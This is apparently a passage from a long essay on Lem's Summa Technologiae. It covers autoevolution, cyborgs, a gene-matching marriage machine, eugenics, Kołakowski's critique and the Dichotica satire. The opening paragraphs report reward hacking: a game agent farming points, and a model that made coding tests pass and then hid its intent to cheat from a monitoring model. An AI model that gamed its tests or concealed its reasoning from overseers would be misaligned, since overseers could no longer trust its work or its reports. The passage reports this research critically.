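Lem's regulator also has real counterparts in systems that reach a measured target but miss its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game with points as its reward. The boat found a lagoon where it could keep circling, hitting the same three targets and repeatedly catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. A case from American hospitals is closer to the two medicines, because it affected people who did not know about it. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on a widely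 used program that chose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The program did not use race as an input, so a check of its inputs would have found nothing wrong.

The resemblance is weaker for the newest language models, because they often write out their reasoning before they act. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. It often said so in its written reasoning, where a second model could detect it, whereas Lem's board had no such record to read. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. In many cases it kept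 cheating but no longer wrote down its intention.

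## Autoevolution: redesigning the human species

Lem's imaginary regulator altered people's bodies by accident, through a tooth medicine and a cure for baldness. In "A Lampoon of Evolution", the eighth and last chapter of *Summa*, Lem asks what would happen if people altered their bodies on purpose. He says that for thousands of years they have survived by changing their surroundings rather than their bodies. He calls man "the last relic of Nature" in a world that people have otherwise built, and he thinks technology will inevitably enter the body too.

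### What is wrong with the body

Lem writes about evolution as if it were an engineer, because he wants to know which of its solutions are worth copying. He says in a note that a designer who insisted on chemical rockets would have to make them ever larger and more complicated, when a different kind of engine would make the complications unnecessary. He thinks a different design would likewise make much of the body's complexity unnecessary.

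His plainest examples come from walking upright. The human pelvis, unlike that of four-legged animals, has to carry the weight of the organs above it, and the sheets of muscle that help hold them up make childbirth harder. Blood collects in the legs and causes varicose veins. As the skull grew, the throat bent at a right angle, so air swirls there and leaves germs on the wall. The ring of lymphatic tissue around the throat ought to stop infections but often becomes infected.

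Lem then makes eight general criticisms. One is that the body has too few spare parts. He cites the physicist Sydney Dancoff's principle that organisms carry only as much surplus genetic information as the species needs to continue. By this principle, a car maker would be content if most of his cars finished the race. Some children are therefore born with serious defects, and an adult can die from one small blocked vessel in the brain when the other organs could have lasted for decades. A machine with 500 parts, all necessary and each 99 per cent reliable, would work less than one time in a hundred. If every part had a spare that always took over when it failed, the machine would work about 95 times in a hundred.

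Natural selection also cannot make an improvement that needs several changes at once. When the heart contracts, it squeezes the vessels that feed it, just when it needs blood most. Lem would prefer an electric organ that moved magnetic blood cells with a changing field, but the heart and the blood would have to change together, since neither change is useful alone. He says evolution could never produce a wheel either, because half a wheel is useless. He was wrong about the wheel, since biologists found in the 1970s that *E. coli*, a bacterium he praises elsewhere in the chapter, swims by turning tiny screws on a rotating shaft. The principle still holds, but Lem underestimated what evolution can produce in small steps.

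Lem makes two more criticisms, one of waste in development and one of the body's rejection of transplants. Human embryos develop gills and a tail as their distant ancestors did, Lem says, and every unnecessary stage is another chance for something to go wrong. This is a poor example, because the embryo's "gills" are really folds of tissue that become the jaw and throat, as he half admits. The second criticism is stronger: each body has its own proteins and attacks foreign ones, so it may destroy a transplanted kidney that would have saved its life. Selection could not have prevented this, because no animal had ever received a transplant.

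Lem also finds evolution illogical and forgetful. Every cell contains the whole plan of the body, so animals of similar complexity should be about equally good at regrowing lost parts, yet the frog is nearly as bad at it as we are. Rodents and sharks have different ways of keeping or renewing their teeth, but old people lose theirs because one species cannot borrow another's invention. When a species dies out, its inventions disappear too. Lem's example is a snake that senses tiny differences in temperature. He attributes this ability to the cobra, but it belongs to pit vipers and some other snakes.

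Lem argues that the major new types of animal arose by luck. Populations carry a reserve of hidden mutations, whose effects appear when a disaster leaves only a few survivors to breed with one another. He compares the survivors to castaways who open a box marked "iron ration" and may find either food or stones.

His last criticism is that everything in the body comes from droplets of protein that work only within a narrow range of temperatures. When a spacecraft accelerates, blood drains from some of the passenger's tissues and bursts the vessels in others, which makes the passenger the weakest part of the ship. A better organism might run on nuclear energy and do without lungs, or grow new limbs or senses when it needed them.

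Lem counts death among the results of this choice of material. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane had suggested that people die from harmful genes that act too late in life for selection to remove them. Lem finds this hard to accept, but his own account is very similar. He says that old mammoths starved because their tusks grew until they crossed, and that selection could not prevent this because the animals had already finished breeding. He adds that no tissue has to die, since tissues can live for years outside the body. But in 1961 the American biologist Leonard Hayflick had found that ordinary human cells in a dish stop dividing after about fifty divisions. Ageing is therefore more basic to the body than Lem thought, but his main point still holds. Selection never favoured a body that lasts, so the lack of one does not prove that it is impossible.

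Lem's mockery is not entirely serious. He estimates that a dividing bacterium handles at least a thousand bits of information a second, while a human mind handles about twenty-five. In the book's conclusion, dated August 1966, he describes the genetic code as a language with twenty letters, the amino acids, that has "written" viruses, hummingbirds and forests without understanding anything. He says this language is worth learning because "it constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies".

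### From repair to a next model

Lem distinguishes three ways of changing the human organism:

1. **Repair.** Doctors accept the body's design. They prevent and cure diseases and replace failing organs with transplants or artificial parts.
2. **Biological autoevolution.** People take over from natural selection. They might only undo the harm that follows when civilisation protects people whom selection would have removed. Or they might plan "the next model" of *Homo sapiens*, with a longer life, less cancer or a larger brain, and introduce it over hundreds or thousands of years so that no generation differs much from its parents.
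3. **Complete redesign.** Engineers reject nature's solution and start again with whatever materials and lifespan they choose.

Lem sometimes reserves the word "autoevolution" for the second of these, but he says there is no need to stay within the limits of biology. People don't ask whether their penicillin came from a mould or a factory, and he sees no reason to refuse steel or Teflon because genes cannot make them.

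Lem expects the change to begin with repair, because repair is hard to keep separate from enhancement. An artificial hand that is faster and stronger than a natural one makes an injured person more capable than a healthy person, and no doctor would deliberately fit a worse hand. Genetics raises a similar problem. Removing a harmful gene is ordinary medicine, but sometimes another gene must take its place, and somebody has to decide what it should do. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. They had no disease to cure, and he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

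Lem's timetable has held up reasonably well. He thought repair would occupy the rest of the twentieth century and the beginning of the twenty-first, and that a radical programme would probably still be impossible in a hundred years. He also dismissed the argument that everyone could live to 150 because a few people do, saying that the same reasoning would imply everyone could be Beethoven.

Lem imagines the technique earlier, in the fifth chapter. Scientists would read the genetic text of an egg cell, write it down in chemical symbols, build new chromosomes from the written copy and let them develop. They could edit the text along the way, and would not have to repeat the millions of years that produced it. In 2010 the American biologist Craig Venter's team built a bacterium's genome from a computer file and used it to run a cell. The human genome is about three thousand times longer, but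 the main difficulty is composing new genetic text, since someone can accurately copy a book in a language they cannot write.

One of Lem's examples is gills for living under water, which would adapt people to a place instead of adapting the place to them. Humans developed physical technology long before biological technology because they could light a fire without knowing why it burned, but couldn't grow fur without knowing a great deal about heredity. This order need not be universal. An intelligent species in the sea, unable to light a fire or smelt metal, might learn to breed its own bodies into new shapes before it built an engine. Such a civilisation could be very old and capable without leaving anything an astronomer could see.

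### The cyborg

In 1960 two American researchers, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, proposed adapting astronauts to space instead of surrounding them with an Earth-like environment, and coined the word "cyborg" for the result. Lem discusses the idea, without naming them, as the only plan scientists had put forward for rebuilding human beings. In *Pasquinade on Evolution*, another translation of the chapter, published on lem.wiki, he says it is "no project of universal rebuilding".

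In Lem's description of the cyborg, surgeons remove the digestive system except for the liver and perhaps part of the pancreas. The jaws and teeth then have no purpose, nor do the lips if the cyborg talks by radio. Small pumps in the body supply food, hormones and drugs, or put the cyborg into hibernation after an accident. The muscles, skin and brain remain, and the cyborg's children do not inherit the changes.

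Lem thinks few patients would survive the operation and that it would achieve little for those who did. The cyborg is no more versatile than an ordinary person, only better suited to places like the Moon or Mars. Doctors can induce hibernation without pumps, and an astronaut could carry devices that inject drugs. He suspects the cyborg was given no lips in order to impress the public. He mainly objects to "degeneralizing man", or producing a different type of human for each task, as ants do. If biochemists wanted to reduce the need for air, he says, they could learn from the whale, which dives for more than an hour.

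Lem was partly attacking a different proposal from Clynes and Kline's. His cyborg consciously controls functions that used to be automatic, whereas they wanted the added devices to work without the astronaut's attention, leaving him free to explore and think. The comparison with ants does apply to their principle of fitting the person to the place. It is less worrying for surgery, whose effects end with the patient, than for inherited changes, which could divide humanity into lasting castes. Gills would raise the same worry if they replaced the lungs, but people with both would be more versatile than before.

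### The machine that arranges marriages

Lem thinks humanity might be redesigned by a nearly invisible method, unlike the brain surgery and babies in bottles that most people imagine. His example is the American computers that had begun to match couples. He says the marriages they arranged were twice as stable as others, but this is weak evidence that the matching helped, because people who pay for careful matching may already be more determined to stay married.

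The "autoevolutionary machine" is a later version of this service. It would work in two steps:

1. The machine compares the personalities and bodies of millions of people and picks out a group of suitable partners for each customer.
2. It then compares genes and strikes out anyone with whom the customer would be likely to have children whom its designers consider undesirable.

Customers still choose freely from those who remain. Marrying against the machine's advice might even become glamorous, as marrying beneath one's class once was. Lem says that excluding likely disabilities would be correct, but he has doubts about excluding low intelligence or unstable personalities. He thinks it is a short step from there to controlling the future development of the species.

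Lem underestimates how far matchmaking by machine is from redesigning the species. Suppose that one person in 25 carries a gene that causes a disease only in children who inherit it from both parents. If people pair at random, one child in 2,500 has the disease. A machine that never pairs two carriers prevents every case, but half the children of each carrier are also carriers, so the gene remains just as common and people would always need the machine. The same applies to intelligence, which Lem thinks the machine could spread quite easily. If clever people marry one another but have no more children than anyone else, there will be more very clever children and more very slow ones, while the average stays roughly the same. To change the species, the machine would have to leave some people with fewer children or none, which those people would notice.

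Dor Yeshorim, a New York organisation, practises the milder version. Since the 1980s it has tested young Orthodox Jews for inherited diseases such as Tay–Sachs and told couples considering marriage whether their genes are compatible. It has prevented a great deal of suffering without trying to direct evolution.

Lem sees a moral problem in the machine's invisibility. A society ought to know about a thousand-year plan to change its heredity, but only people trained in medicine, anthropology and genetics could follow the reasons for it. Announcing a plan that people cannot judge amounts to imposing it on them. He had faced the same problem with the regulator and its advisory board. The marriage machine is less dangerous in one respect, because customers can refuse its advice. But they are deciding only about their own marriages, and they have not been consulted about the plan for the species.

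### The argument for taking charge

Lem presents much of his case as a debate between a supporter of redesign and two kinds of opponent. Its main steps are these:

1. The human body is one possible design among many, and not the best.
2. People will learn how to change it.
3. That knowledge will make them responsible for the result, as evolution never was.
4. The people who result may be as remote from us as we are from the Neanderthals.

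The conclusion is that people will have to decide whether to redesign themselves, not that they should. Leaving the body alone will then be a decision too.

Engineers, unlike evolution, need not pass through a series of forms that each work, so it is easy to accept that other designs are possible, but this does not show that any of them would be better as a whole. Lem's more rational opponent points out that machines beat the body on single measures such as speed or strength, but that nobody has combined all these advantages in one system. The eight charges don't answer this, because most of them criticise one part at a time. In a note on reliability, Lem doubts whether engineers will ever surpass evolution in making very complicated things that keep working, which is a serious reason to doubt complete redesign, though not repair.

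Another difficulty is that one gene may do several things. Lem asks whether getting rid of epilepsy would also have meant losing Dostoevsky, who had it. Sickle-cell disease is a better-established example. Children who inherit the gene from both parents become gravely ill, but those who inherit it from one are better protected against malaria. A planner who knew only about the illness and removed the gene would have removed the protection too.

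Lem is too sure that people will use the knowledge once they have it. His supporter of redesign argues that anyone who has accepted artificial joints is already on the way to it, and that "man cannot change the world without changing himself". But laws and professional rules have so far held back inherited changes far more than repairs. Lem's certainty also limits responsibility, because if the transformation is inevitable, people can be responsible only for its form and speed. Lem comes close to admitting this when he confesses that the supporter feels the same revulsion as the opponents but believes the change must come, and is therefore "looking for all kinds of reasons that would support it". The supporter is not weighing the conclusion, since he believes he cannot avoid it.

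His defence of acting on incomplete knowledge is better. He argues that people who waited for complete knowledge would wait for ever. A Nobel prizewinner in genetics had said he did not want to live to see such powers because of the terrible responsibility, and Lem thinks this unworthy of a scientist. He compares those who oppose every intervention on principle to a millionaire's son who condemns wealth while living on his father's money, because they use medicines that earlier generations resisted for the same reasons.

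Lem also argues that governments were already damaging people's genes with fallout from nuclear tests, so excessive caution about deliberate changes would be odd. This is a bad argument, because one reckless act does not justify another. Lem's own test is whether an act can be undone, and by that test people should be much more careful about changing genes that spread through a population than about implanting an artificial heart.

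### Who decides what is better

"First of all, we need to think what it is that we actually want," Lem writes, and then finds it hard to say. He considers a lifespan of six thousand years, which he takes to be the age of the oldest sequoias (nearly double their real age). But someone who lived for geological ages would have to forget most of the past or store it outside the body. In a note to the seventh chapter, he adds that if people became almost indestructible, hardly anyone could have children, because the world would fill up. He concludes that long life, though it seems an obvious improvement, has to serve some other purpose.

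He does say that the new model should, above all, be able to keep changing as its civilisation requires. This resembles a test of progress he takes from the British biologist Julian Huxley, which counts a form of life as advanced if it can lead to further stages. Designing for change is prudent because it leaves later generations free to correct mistakes, but it gives them no way to decide what counts as a mistake. Lem imagines people of the distant future agreeing that "we will not change, we will not invent" (lem.wiki's translation). He calls this the least probable thing in the whole book, but does not ask whether it would be wrong.

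Lem's own example shows the danger of choosing the wrong standard. He cites the anatomist Raymond Dart's theory that our ancestors hunted and ate one another for three-quarters of a million years, and that this left us more inclined to evil than to good. Lem says that if this is true, correcting the fault would be desirable, though he does not know how to do it. Dart based his theory on broken bones in South African caves, but later researchers concluded that leopards, hyenas and other animals had left most of them there. A thousand-year programme based on Dart's theory would therefore have tried to breed out the effects of something that probably never happened.

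Lem leaves these decisions to people, not machines, but as with the choice of a civilisation's path, he does not say how parents, states or religions would settle their disagreements. Both his 1971 satire about a planet whose inhabitants can take any shape and the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski's charge that the book is utopian touch on this gap.

### Transformation or extinction

One of the opponents in Lem's debate calls the complete redesign of humanity collective suicide. The opponent argues that if a robot with a crystal brain succeeded man, people would have let their own tools push them out of their place in nature, even if civilisation appeared to continue. The supporter answers that he wants to remove what is imperfect and keep everything of value, not create robots.

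Replacement alone cannot be the objection to autoevolution, because every species survives by replacing its members. Nearly everyone alive in 1900 had died by 2000, yet humanity survived. The important question is what the old pass on to the young, and Lem's characters disagree about that.

The opponent thinks that what matters is bound up with the body. Love, art and language all depend on it, and even the word "spirit" comes from breathing. Our weaknesses have become values over the centuries, and a nearly immortal creature would lack most of the old human problems rather than solve them. The supporter replies that the body has also shaped ideas we could do without. The sexual organs lie next to the organs of excretion for reasons that go back to the amphibians, and he thinks this placement helped to persuade people that sex was sinful. He may be right, but he has not answered the opponent,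 because removing one harmful idea is different from making most of what people have written unintelligible to their descendants.

Others may care most that someone remains to have experiences. Lem thinks that consciousness depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. He discusses a story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov in which a crowd of people, each passing on simple signals, translates a sentence from Portuguese into Russian although none of them understands it. Dneprov's character concludes that translating machines do not think. Lem sides with a critic who replied that no single nerve cell understands anything either, yet the brain does. If he is right, successors made of other materials could have lives worth living, though that would not make them human.

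Lem's slow plan avoids the worst of the problem. Nobody dies because of it, parents bring up each new generation, and people can stop if they dislike where it is going. But he also says that surgery and arranged marriages may produce similar results at different speeds. Going slowly is fairer to the living, but a final creature that is alien to us would be just as alien after forty generations as after one.

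Lem used the Neanderthals as an example of people who survive only as a zoological term. He thought that our ancestors displaced them and probably also interbred with them. Geneticists confirmed the interbreeding in 2010, and most people outside Africa have inherited one or two per cent of their genes from Neanderthals, but nothing remains of Neanderthal languages or beliefs. Whether that counts as survival depends on what one wanted to survive. In *Golem XIV* a machine presents its human listeners with a harsher version of the choice about what should survive.

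Zylinska writes that Lem does not mourn the change or defend the unity of the human organism. That is true when he writes as an engineer, but he also gives opponents of the change good arguments and admits to sharing their feelings. He claims at most that the transformation may turn out to be good.

### Eugenics, transhumanism and technological evolution

Eugenics, a word the English scientist Francis Galton coined in 1883, meant improving a population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. Governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in its name. Autoevolution is broader and includes changes that children do not inherit, such as artificial organs, and characteristics that no human being has ever had, such as gills. It need not rank existing people. But Lem's marriage machine does rank them, or at least their possible children. This part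 of his scheme is eugenics without force, because customers follow the machine's advice willingly but the advice still depends on somebody's list of undesirable people.

Huxley, whom Lem cites on progress, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Like Lem, he thought that human beings had become responsible for the future of evolution, and he had long supported eugenics. But he used "transhumanism" to mean "man remaining man" while realising the possibilities of human nature, largely through better social conditions and education. Huxley regarded this as humanity's destiny. Lem does not believe that humanity has a destiny, and he considers changes after which people would no longer be human.

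Autoevolution is deliberate by definition, so it should be easiest to distinguish from technological evolution, but the marriage machine blurs the difference. Its customers want happy marriages and its makers want customers, so if the machine changed human heredity, nobody would have intended it. That would be technological evolution acting on the human body. The change would count as autoevolution in Lem's sense only if people knew it was happening and had some means of stopping it.

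## Is autoevolution a utopia? Kołakowski's objection and Lem's satire

Leszek Kołakowski called *Summa* utopian in 1964, the year it came out. He taught philosophy in Warsaw and had begun as a committed communist, but by then he was in trouble with the party for rethinking Marx. His article, "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), ran that November as the book-of-the-month review in *Twórczość*, then the most important Polish literary journal. Lem was still arguing with it in the 1990s. In the meantime he had written a comic story in which he made a stronger case against autoevolution than Kołakowski had.

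### Telephones to Pruszków

Kołakowski admired the book and admitted that he could not judge it properly. According to Majewski, who quotes the review at length, Kołakowski complained that Lem fused solid information with fantasy, which made the wildest ideas sound as practical as a plan for another bridge over the Vistula, and much more practical than new water filters for Warsaw. He supposed that remarks on travel between galaxies might still be useful in a country where people dreamed of razor blades that shaved and a telephone line to the suburb of Pruszków that did not cut out.

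The joke has a serious side, because engineers had known for decades how to connect a city to its suburbs. The way the state ran the economy made the telephone unreliable for Poles, and no new invention would have changed that. Lem knew this, since he had described the delayed signals of central planning in *Dialogi*, but in *Summa* he mostly wrote as if a possible technology would eventually reach the people who needed it.

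Kołakowski's main charge was about values. He called Lem "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", by which he meant someone convinced that technology can solve every real human problem. He thought Lem reduced people's metaphysical needs to physiology and cybernetics, and accused him of wanting to liquidate philosophy. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had asked what modern science had left of philosophy, and Kołakowski answered that everything was still there.

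The charge is easier to understand in light of *The Presence of Myth*, a book Kołakowski wrote two years after the review and which Kolwas (2010) describes in *Kołakowski i Lem*. Kołakowski there divides culture into two trunks, one that gives rise to technology and its extension, science, and another that gives rise to myth and the metaphysical questions that have no technical use. People cannot avoid these questions, because pain, the death of someone close and the thought of their own death show them that the world is indifferent to what they care about.

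The word "real" matters in Kołakowski's definition of a technocrat, because anyone who believes that technology can solve all real problems can protect that belief by calling the remaining problems unreal. Lem could be suspected of this in the last chapter of *Summa*, where he discusses death largely as a result of evolution's poor choice of material, which a better designer might correct. Kołakowski could reply that a person who lived for six thousand years would still lose friends and still wonder what those years were for.

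### Lem's answers

Lem replied in 1965, when the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* published a discussion of the book. He said he was an ideologist of technocracy only in the way that a man in a dinghy in mid-ocean is an ideologist of oars and sails. He said he kept repeating that only another technology could cure the effects of technology because he believed it was true, and that he took no pleasure in it.

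Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, supports Lem if "technocrat" has its ordinary, narrow meaning of someone who wants experts or machines to govern. Lem had rejected any society that a machine keeps in balance, just as he had earlier warned against rule by bureaucrats. His story of the regulator and the two harmless medicines is an argument against technocracy in this sense. But Kołakowski's definition was wider, and the dinghy comparison doesn't answer it, because oars can keep a man alive and take him where he wants to go only if he knows where that is.

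Lem's long answer to Kołakowski came in 1991 in "Trzydzieści lat później" ("Thirty Years Later"), an article for the popular science magazine *Wiedza i Życie*. About half of it consists of extracts from *Summa*. Virtual reality was in the news, and Lem set out to show that he had predicted it in his chapter on "phantomatics", his name for machines that would surround a person with an artificial world. Unlike a film or a novel, a phantomatic world would respond to everything its visitor did. If the machine were good enough, someone who left it could never be sure they had not entered another illusion. Kołakowski had treated all this as a fairy tale, and he had since reprinted his review unchanged in the collection *In Praise of Inconsistency*. According to Leś, Lem never forgave him for that. Lem, meanwhile, kept revising *Summa* and adding commentaries to it.

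Lem had a fair reply to Kołakowski's objection that the book mixed fact and fantasy, because one of the things Kołakowski had called fantasy now existed in a crude form. But this helped his case less than he thought, since one success doesn't show that the book's other forecasts, such as molecules that would grow into theories, were sound. A few years later Lem admitted that he had been carried away by enthusiastic press reports. He wrote that the virtual reality of the day compared with phantomatics roughly as the steam tricycle of 1769 compares with a new Mercedes.

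Lem also took virtual reality as proof that technology can invade philosophy. He had a point, since the old puzzle of whether the whole world might be an illusion becomes more pressing when a company sells illusions. But virtual reality does not solve that puzzle, and it raises another question that engineers cannot settle either. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people should plug themselves into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. He expected most of them to refuse, and philosophers still disagree about whether they would have a good reason. On this evidence, Kołakowski was right that technology does not abolish philosophy's questions, and it also adds new ones.

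Kołakowski's objection about values therefore stands. He had said that Lem left no room for questions about what is worth wanting, and Lem answered that somebody had built one of his machines. The exchange ended badly, with Lem bringing up Kołakowski's communist youth and Kołakowski replying that his review had been mostly praise and that the art of vanity lies in concealing it. Majewski attributes the quarrel to a misunderstanding, while Kolwas thinks the two men's views of the world were too far apart for them to discuss anything. Kolwas's explanation fits the articles better, but it does not fit all of Lem's work, since "The Twenty-First Voyage" shows that he understood Kołakowski's question perfectly well.

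### What happened on Dichotica

Lem published that story in 1971 in *The Star Diaries*, a cycle about the space traveller Ijon Tichy, a comic character similar to Gulliver and Baron Münchhausen. Tichy lands on the planet Dichotica, where furniture and crockery grow wild in the parks, and an order of robot monks hides him underground. He learns the planet's history from the books they lend him.

The Dichoticans' autoevolution began much as Lem had imagined it in *Summa*. They refused to accept death, and their scientists learned to design, copy and resurrect people. In 2401 three of these scientists made it possible to change the body and mind without limit, expecting everyone to choose health, beauty and harmony. For a while everyone did. The constitution guaranteed each citizen whatever physical or mental qualities seemed most desirable.

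Then fashion took over, and young women grew jewellery out of their skin while young men wore cockscombs and double jaws. Within twenty years there were political parties, with the majority party wanting people to have more organs and the minority party fewer. The state set up a Soma and Psyche Planning Board, which split into offices for lips, figures, and fingers and toes, but they all failed to keep the changes in order.

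In the next period, which Lem calls a baroque, a theorist named Merg Brb complained that nature had given the body pleasure only where it helped survival. Young designers at the Planning Board responded by inventing new organs of pleasure, with new instincts and arts to go with them. Rebels protested by putting eyes in their armpits and growing tentacles so long that the wearers needed help carrying them. The protest collapsed because the rebels opposed the baroque but had no aim of their own. Other Dichoticans enlarged their brains until they could no longer move around.

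A violent reaction followed, and civilisation went backwards. Hills of living flesh lay in the parks. A dictator, Dzomber Glaubon, brought back one standard body and abolished sex, but the Dichoticans later returned to their old habits. By the time Tichy arrives, the robots are the only beings on the planet with a human shape.

On a walk above ground he hears someone screaming in a pavilion and sees machines torturing a Dichotican to death. They then restore the victim, who yawns, looks round and pulls the handle to start again. The prior explains that people go there to experience their own deaths, and that modern bodies can turn the pain into pleasure.

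### When wishes can be changed too

Lem's argument follows from the order of these events. While the Dichoticans were sick and mortal, they had reasons to change themselves and could agree on them. Once everybody was healthy, the only reason left to prefer one body to another was wanting it. But their constitutional right covered minds as well as bodies, so a person who longed for tentacles could either grow them or have the longing removed, and the longing itself could not settle which to do. Before choosing a body, people would have to choose what to want, and they could base that choice only on other wishes, which were just as easy to change.

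Pain and death would normally put a stop to this, since a person in agony has a reason to make it end, whatever the current fashion. In the pavilion, pain is enjoyable and death lasts a few minutes, so neither gives anyone a reason to stop. Lem had said in *Summa* that killing would become a much less serious offence if doctors could revive the dead. He takes that idea to its conclusion in the pavilion, and it horrifies Tichy.

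A government cannot supply the missing reason either. In *Summa*, Lem had left open who would choose the new human design. On Dichotica he tries individual rights, political parties, a planning office and a dictator, and all of them fail. The dictator gets his way for a time, but he can only order people to have a certain body. He has no better argument for that body than they had for theirs, so they have no reason to keep it once the coercion ends.

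Lem was mocking himself as much as anybody. Merg Brb complains that nature provided only for survival, and Lem makes a similar complaint throughout "A Lampoon of Evolution". In *Summa* this complaint supports the case for redesign, but on Dichotica it leads to the invention of instincts that have no purpose beyond themselves.

The story is a weak proof that autoevolution must end this way. According to Tichy's books, most of the monstrous bodies came from breakdowns in the body-building machinery, not from choice, and such breakdowns call for better maintenance. People also don't revise all their wishes at once. Someone who cares about her friends can refuse any alteration that would cost her their company, and as long as she keeps that concern, she can judge her other wishes by it. The Dichoticans lose every standard only because Lem gives them centuries, in which each generation inherits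 a little less from the one before. The danger he describes is that unlimited choice provides no standards and may gradually wear away the ones people started with.

Majewski compares the story with present-day gender studies, which he thinks is helping to destroy the old understanding of bodily and sexual identity. He takes the comedy too literally. The Dichoticans' problem is that nobody can say any longer why one variety should matter more than another; variety alone does them little harm. Writers on gender, moreover, mostly discuss what societies make of the bodies people already have.

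### The monks who will not act

The rest of the story concerns the religion of the robot monks, the Demolitian Friars. The planet once had a faith much like Christianity, but technology undermined its doctrines one by one. Once people could be copied and resurrected, the immortal soul and the idea that nobody can be two people no longer made sense. The monks are the last believers. Their creed leaves room for doubt, and they ask God for nothing.

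Technicians can now produce belief. The monks have the means to convert the planet but refuse to use them. Their rule is *non agam*, "I will not act".

The monks have the same problem with faith that the Dichoticans have with the body. If a machine can make a person believe in God, it can as easily make the person disbelieve, so the resulting belief has nothing to do with whether God exists. The monks therefore leave minds alone, because although they can't prove that their faith is true, they can avoid turning it into something people install and remove.

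Majewski points out how far this is from *Summa*, where Lem assumes that people will sooner or later do whatever they are able to do. He thought the least likely outcome was that people would decide to stop changing and inventing. On Dichotica, Lem has machines make that decision instead of people.

Lem doesn't present the monks' restraint as a solution. They ignore the victim screaming in the pavilion, and they do nothing for the people above ground. Their position is honest but very bleak. In the line that Wielewska-Baka (2013) uses as a motto in *Przyszłość religii*, the speaker says that all they can do is stay on among the dried-up channels beside a fossilised rat.

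In 1969, the year after Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception, Lem published a short article, "Autoewolucja", that counted contraceptives among autoevolutionary practices. He predicted that the Catholic Church would never accept a thorough redesign of the human species, and that such a redesign would bring the greatest conflict yet between faith and empirical knowledge.

### Four readings

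Critics disagree about how much of a utopian Lem was, partly because they mean different things by the word.

Majewski uses the sociologist Karl Mannheim's definition of a utopia as any system of thought that calls for a change in the social order, even if it doesn't promise perfection. On this definition, Majewski says, *Summa* is a utopia because Lem presents autoevolution as inevitable, and a liberal one because the project works out well only if people are rational enough to use their tools sensibly. He compares Lem's position to selling a computer with two manuals, one on how to operate it and another on how to use it virtuously. The buyer needs the first manual to run the computer but can throw the second away.

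The text supports this. Lem describes the techniques in detail and relies on people's good sense for nearly everything else. Majewski also notices that this good sense has to be a lasting part of human nature, even though Lem expects people to redesign human nature. Mannheim's definition fits less well, because he was thinking of people who call for change, while Lem more often says that change is coming and that we should think about it.

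Frelik calls the book an impossible utopia and finds it unusual for Lem to leave out society, since politics is present in most of his other writing. For example, Lem says what the marriage machine would compare and whom it would exclude, but not who would own it or who would draw up its list of undesirable children. When he adds parties, offices and dictators in the Dichotica story, the utopia collapses.

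Jerzy Jarzębski, a leading Polish critic of Lem, finds in Lem's novels of the early 1950s a trust in reason that they never justify. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, writes that science in these novels can cope with any problem and an enlightened society sheds its conflicts automatically. He allows that the official style of those years may partly explain this outlook. He later described Lem more generally as close to modernism, with its belief in the supremacy of Reason and in progress as the motor of history. Wojewoda (2018), in *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie*, calls that judgement rather shallow and reads the future in *Summa* as in some ways an anti-utopia. The pages on phantomatics support her reading, since they describe pleasure-seekers who never want to leave the machine. But the chapter on information farming fits Jarzębski's view, because Lem's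 remedy for a glut of knowledge is a new way of producing more.

Jarzębski did not think Lem stayed so trusting. In his view, Lem's later fiction presents paradises in order to expose them. In *Return from the Stars* (1961), every child undergoes a procedure that removes aggression, but it also removes their taste for risk. In *Stanislaw Lem's Star Diaries* (1986), Jarzębski identifies the presumptuousness of the intellect as the common theme of the cycle that includes the Dichotica story.

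In *Futurologie und Pessimismus*, Gräfrath places Lem close to Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who thought that people swing between want and boredom and never reach lasting happiness. Gräfrath relies mainly on Lem's comic tales of the inventors Trurl and Klapaucius. In one, Klapaucius finds the most advanced civilisation in the universe, a few hundred beings who lie on jewelled cushions in a desert full of rubbish, scratching themselves. Their machine tells him that they have tried to make others happy 64,513 times and always failed. Success seems to require changing people's characters first, which the beings rejected as a kind of murder because it would replace the people they meant to help with different ones.

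That is a serious argument against autoevolution, and more precise than the charge of collective suicide that Lem gives an opponent in *Summa*. It applies only where a change removes whatever made the person want it. Curing someone's depression, by contrast, leaves the same person in better spirits.

Gräfrath also uses a parable that Trurl tells a pupil. Trurl has bought a ladder that sticks out two metres above the roof. The steps up to the roof have an obvious purpose, but the climber has to invent one for the steps above it. Trurl compares reason to this ladder. The parable fits Dichotica, whose people first changed themselves for good reasons, to gain health and long life, and then had to invent reasons for further changes.

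One of Gräfrath's explanations is harder to accept. To explain why Lem's utopias keep turning into anti-utopias, he cites Schopenhauer's view that literature can portray the struggle for happiness but never lasting happiness. If that is the reason, Dichotica had to go wrong because of the limits of literature, and its fate is no evidence of what real people would do with the same powers.

*Summa* does not fit neatly into the "spiral of pessimism" that Czapliński, in *Lem – spirala pesymizmu*, traces from Lem's early utopias to the anti-utopias that followed. Lem had already published *Eden* in 1959, about a planet whose hidden rulers tried to replace the population with mutants of their own design, failed, and condemned the failures to death as "sick persons". He therefore knew what could go wrong with a planned species five years before he wrote his most hopeful pages about one. Leś has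 the most convincing explanation: the confident engineer's view in *Summa* is one of several competing views of the world that Lem tried out, and he treated this confidence ironically in other books.

### Forecasters without a compass

Lem wrote *Summa* with almost no access to Western work on the future, the science fiction writer Marek Oramus recalls in Culture.pl's interview *Sci-Fi Author Marek Oramus on Stanisław Lem*. By the end of the 1960s forecasting had become a profession. Its best-known practitioner was the American strategist Herman Kahn, who published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967 and built it around a "surprise-free" projection of existing trends. Lem had blamed this habit of extending existing trends for the nineteenth century's visions of a future full of balloons. According to Gräfrath, he thought futurology of Kahn's kind impossible, and experience kept confirming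 his opinion.

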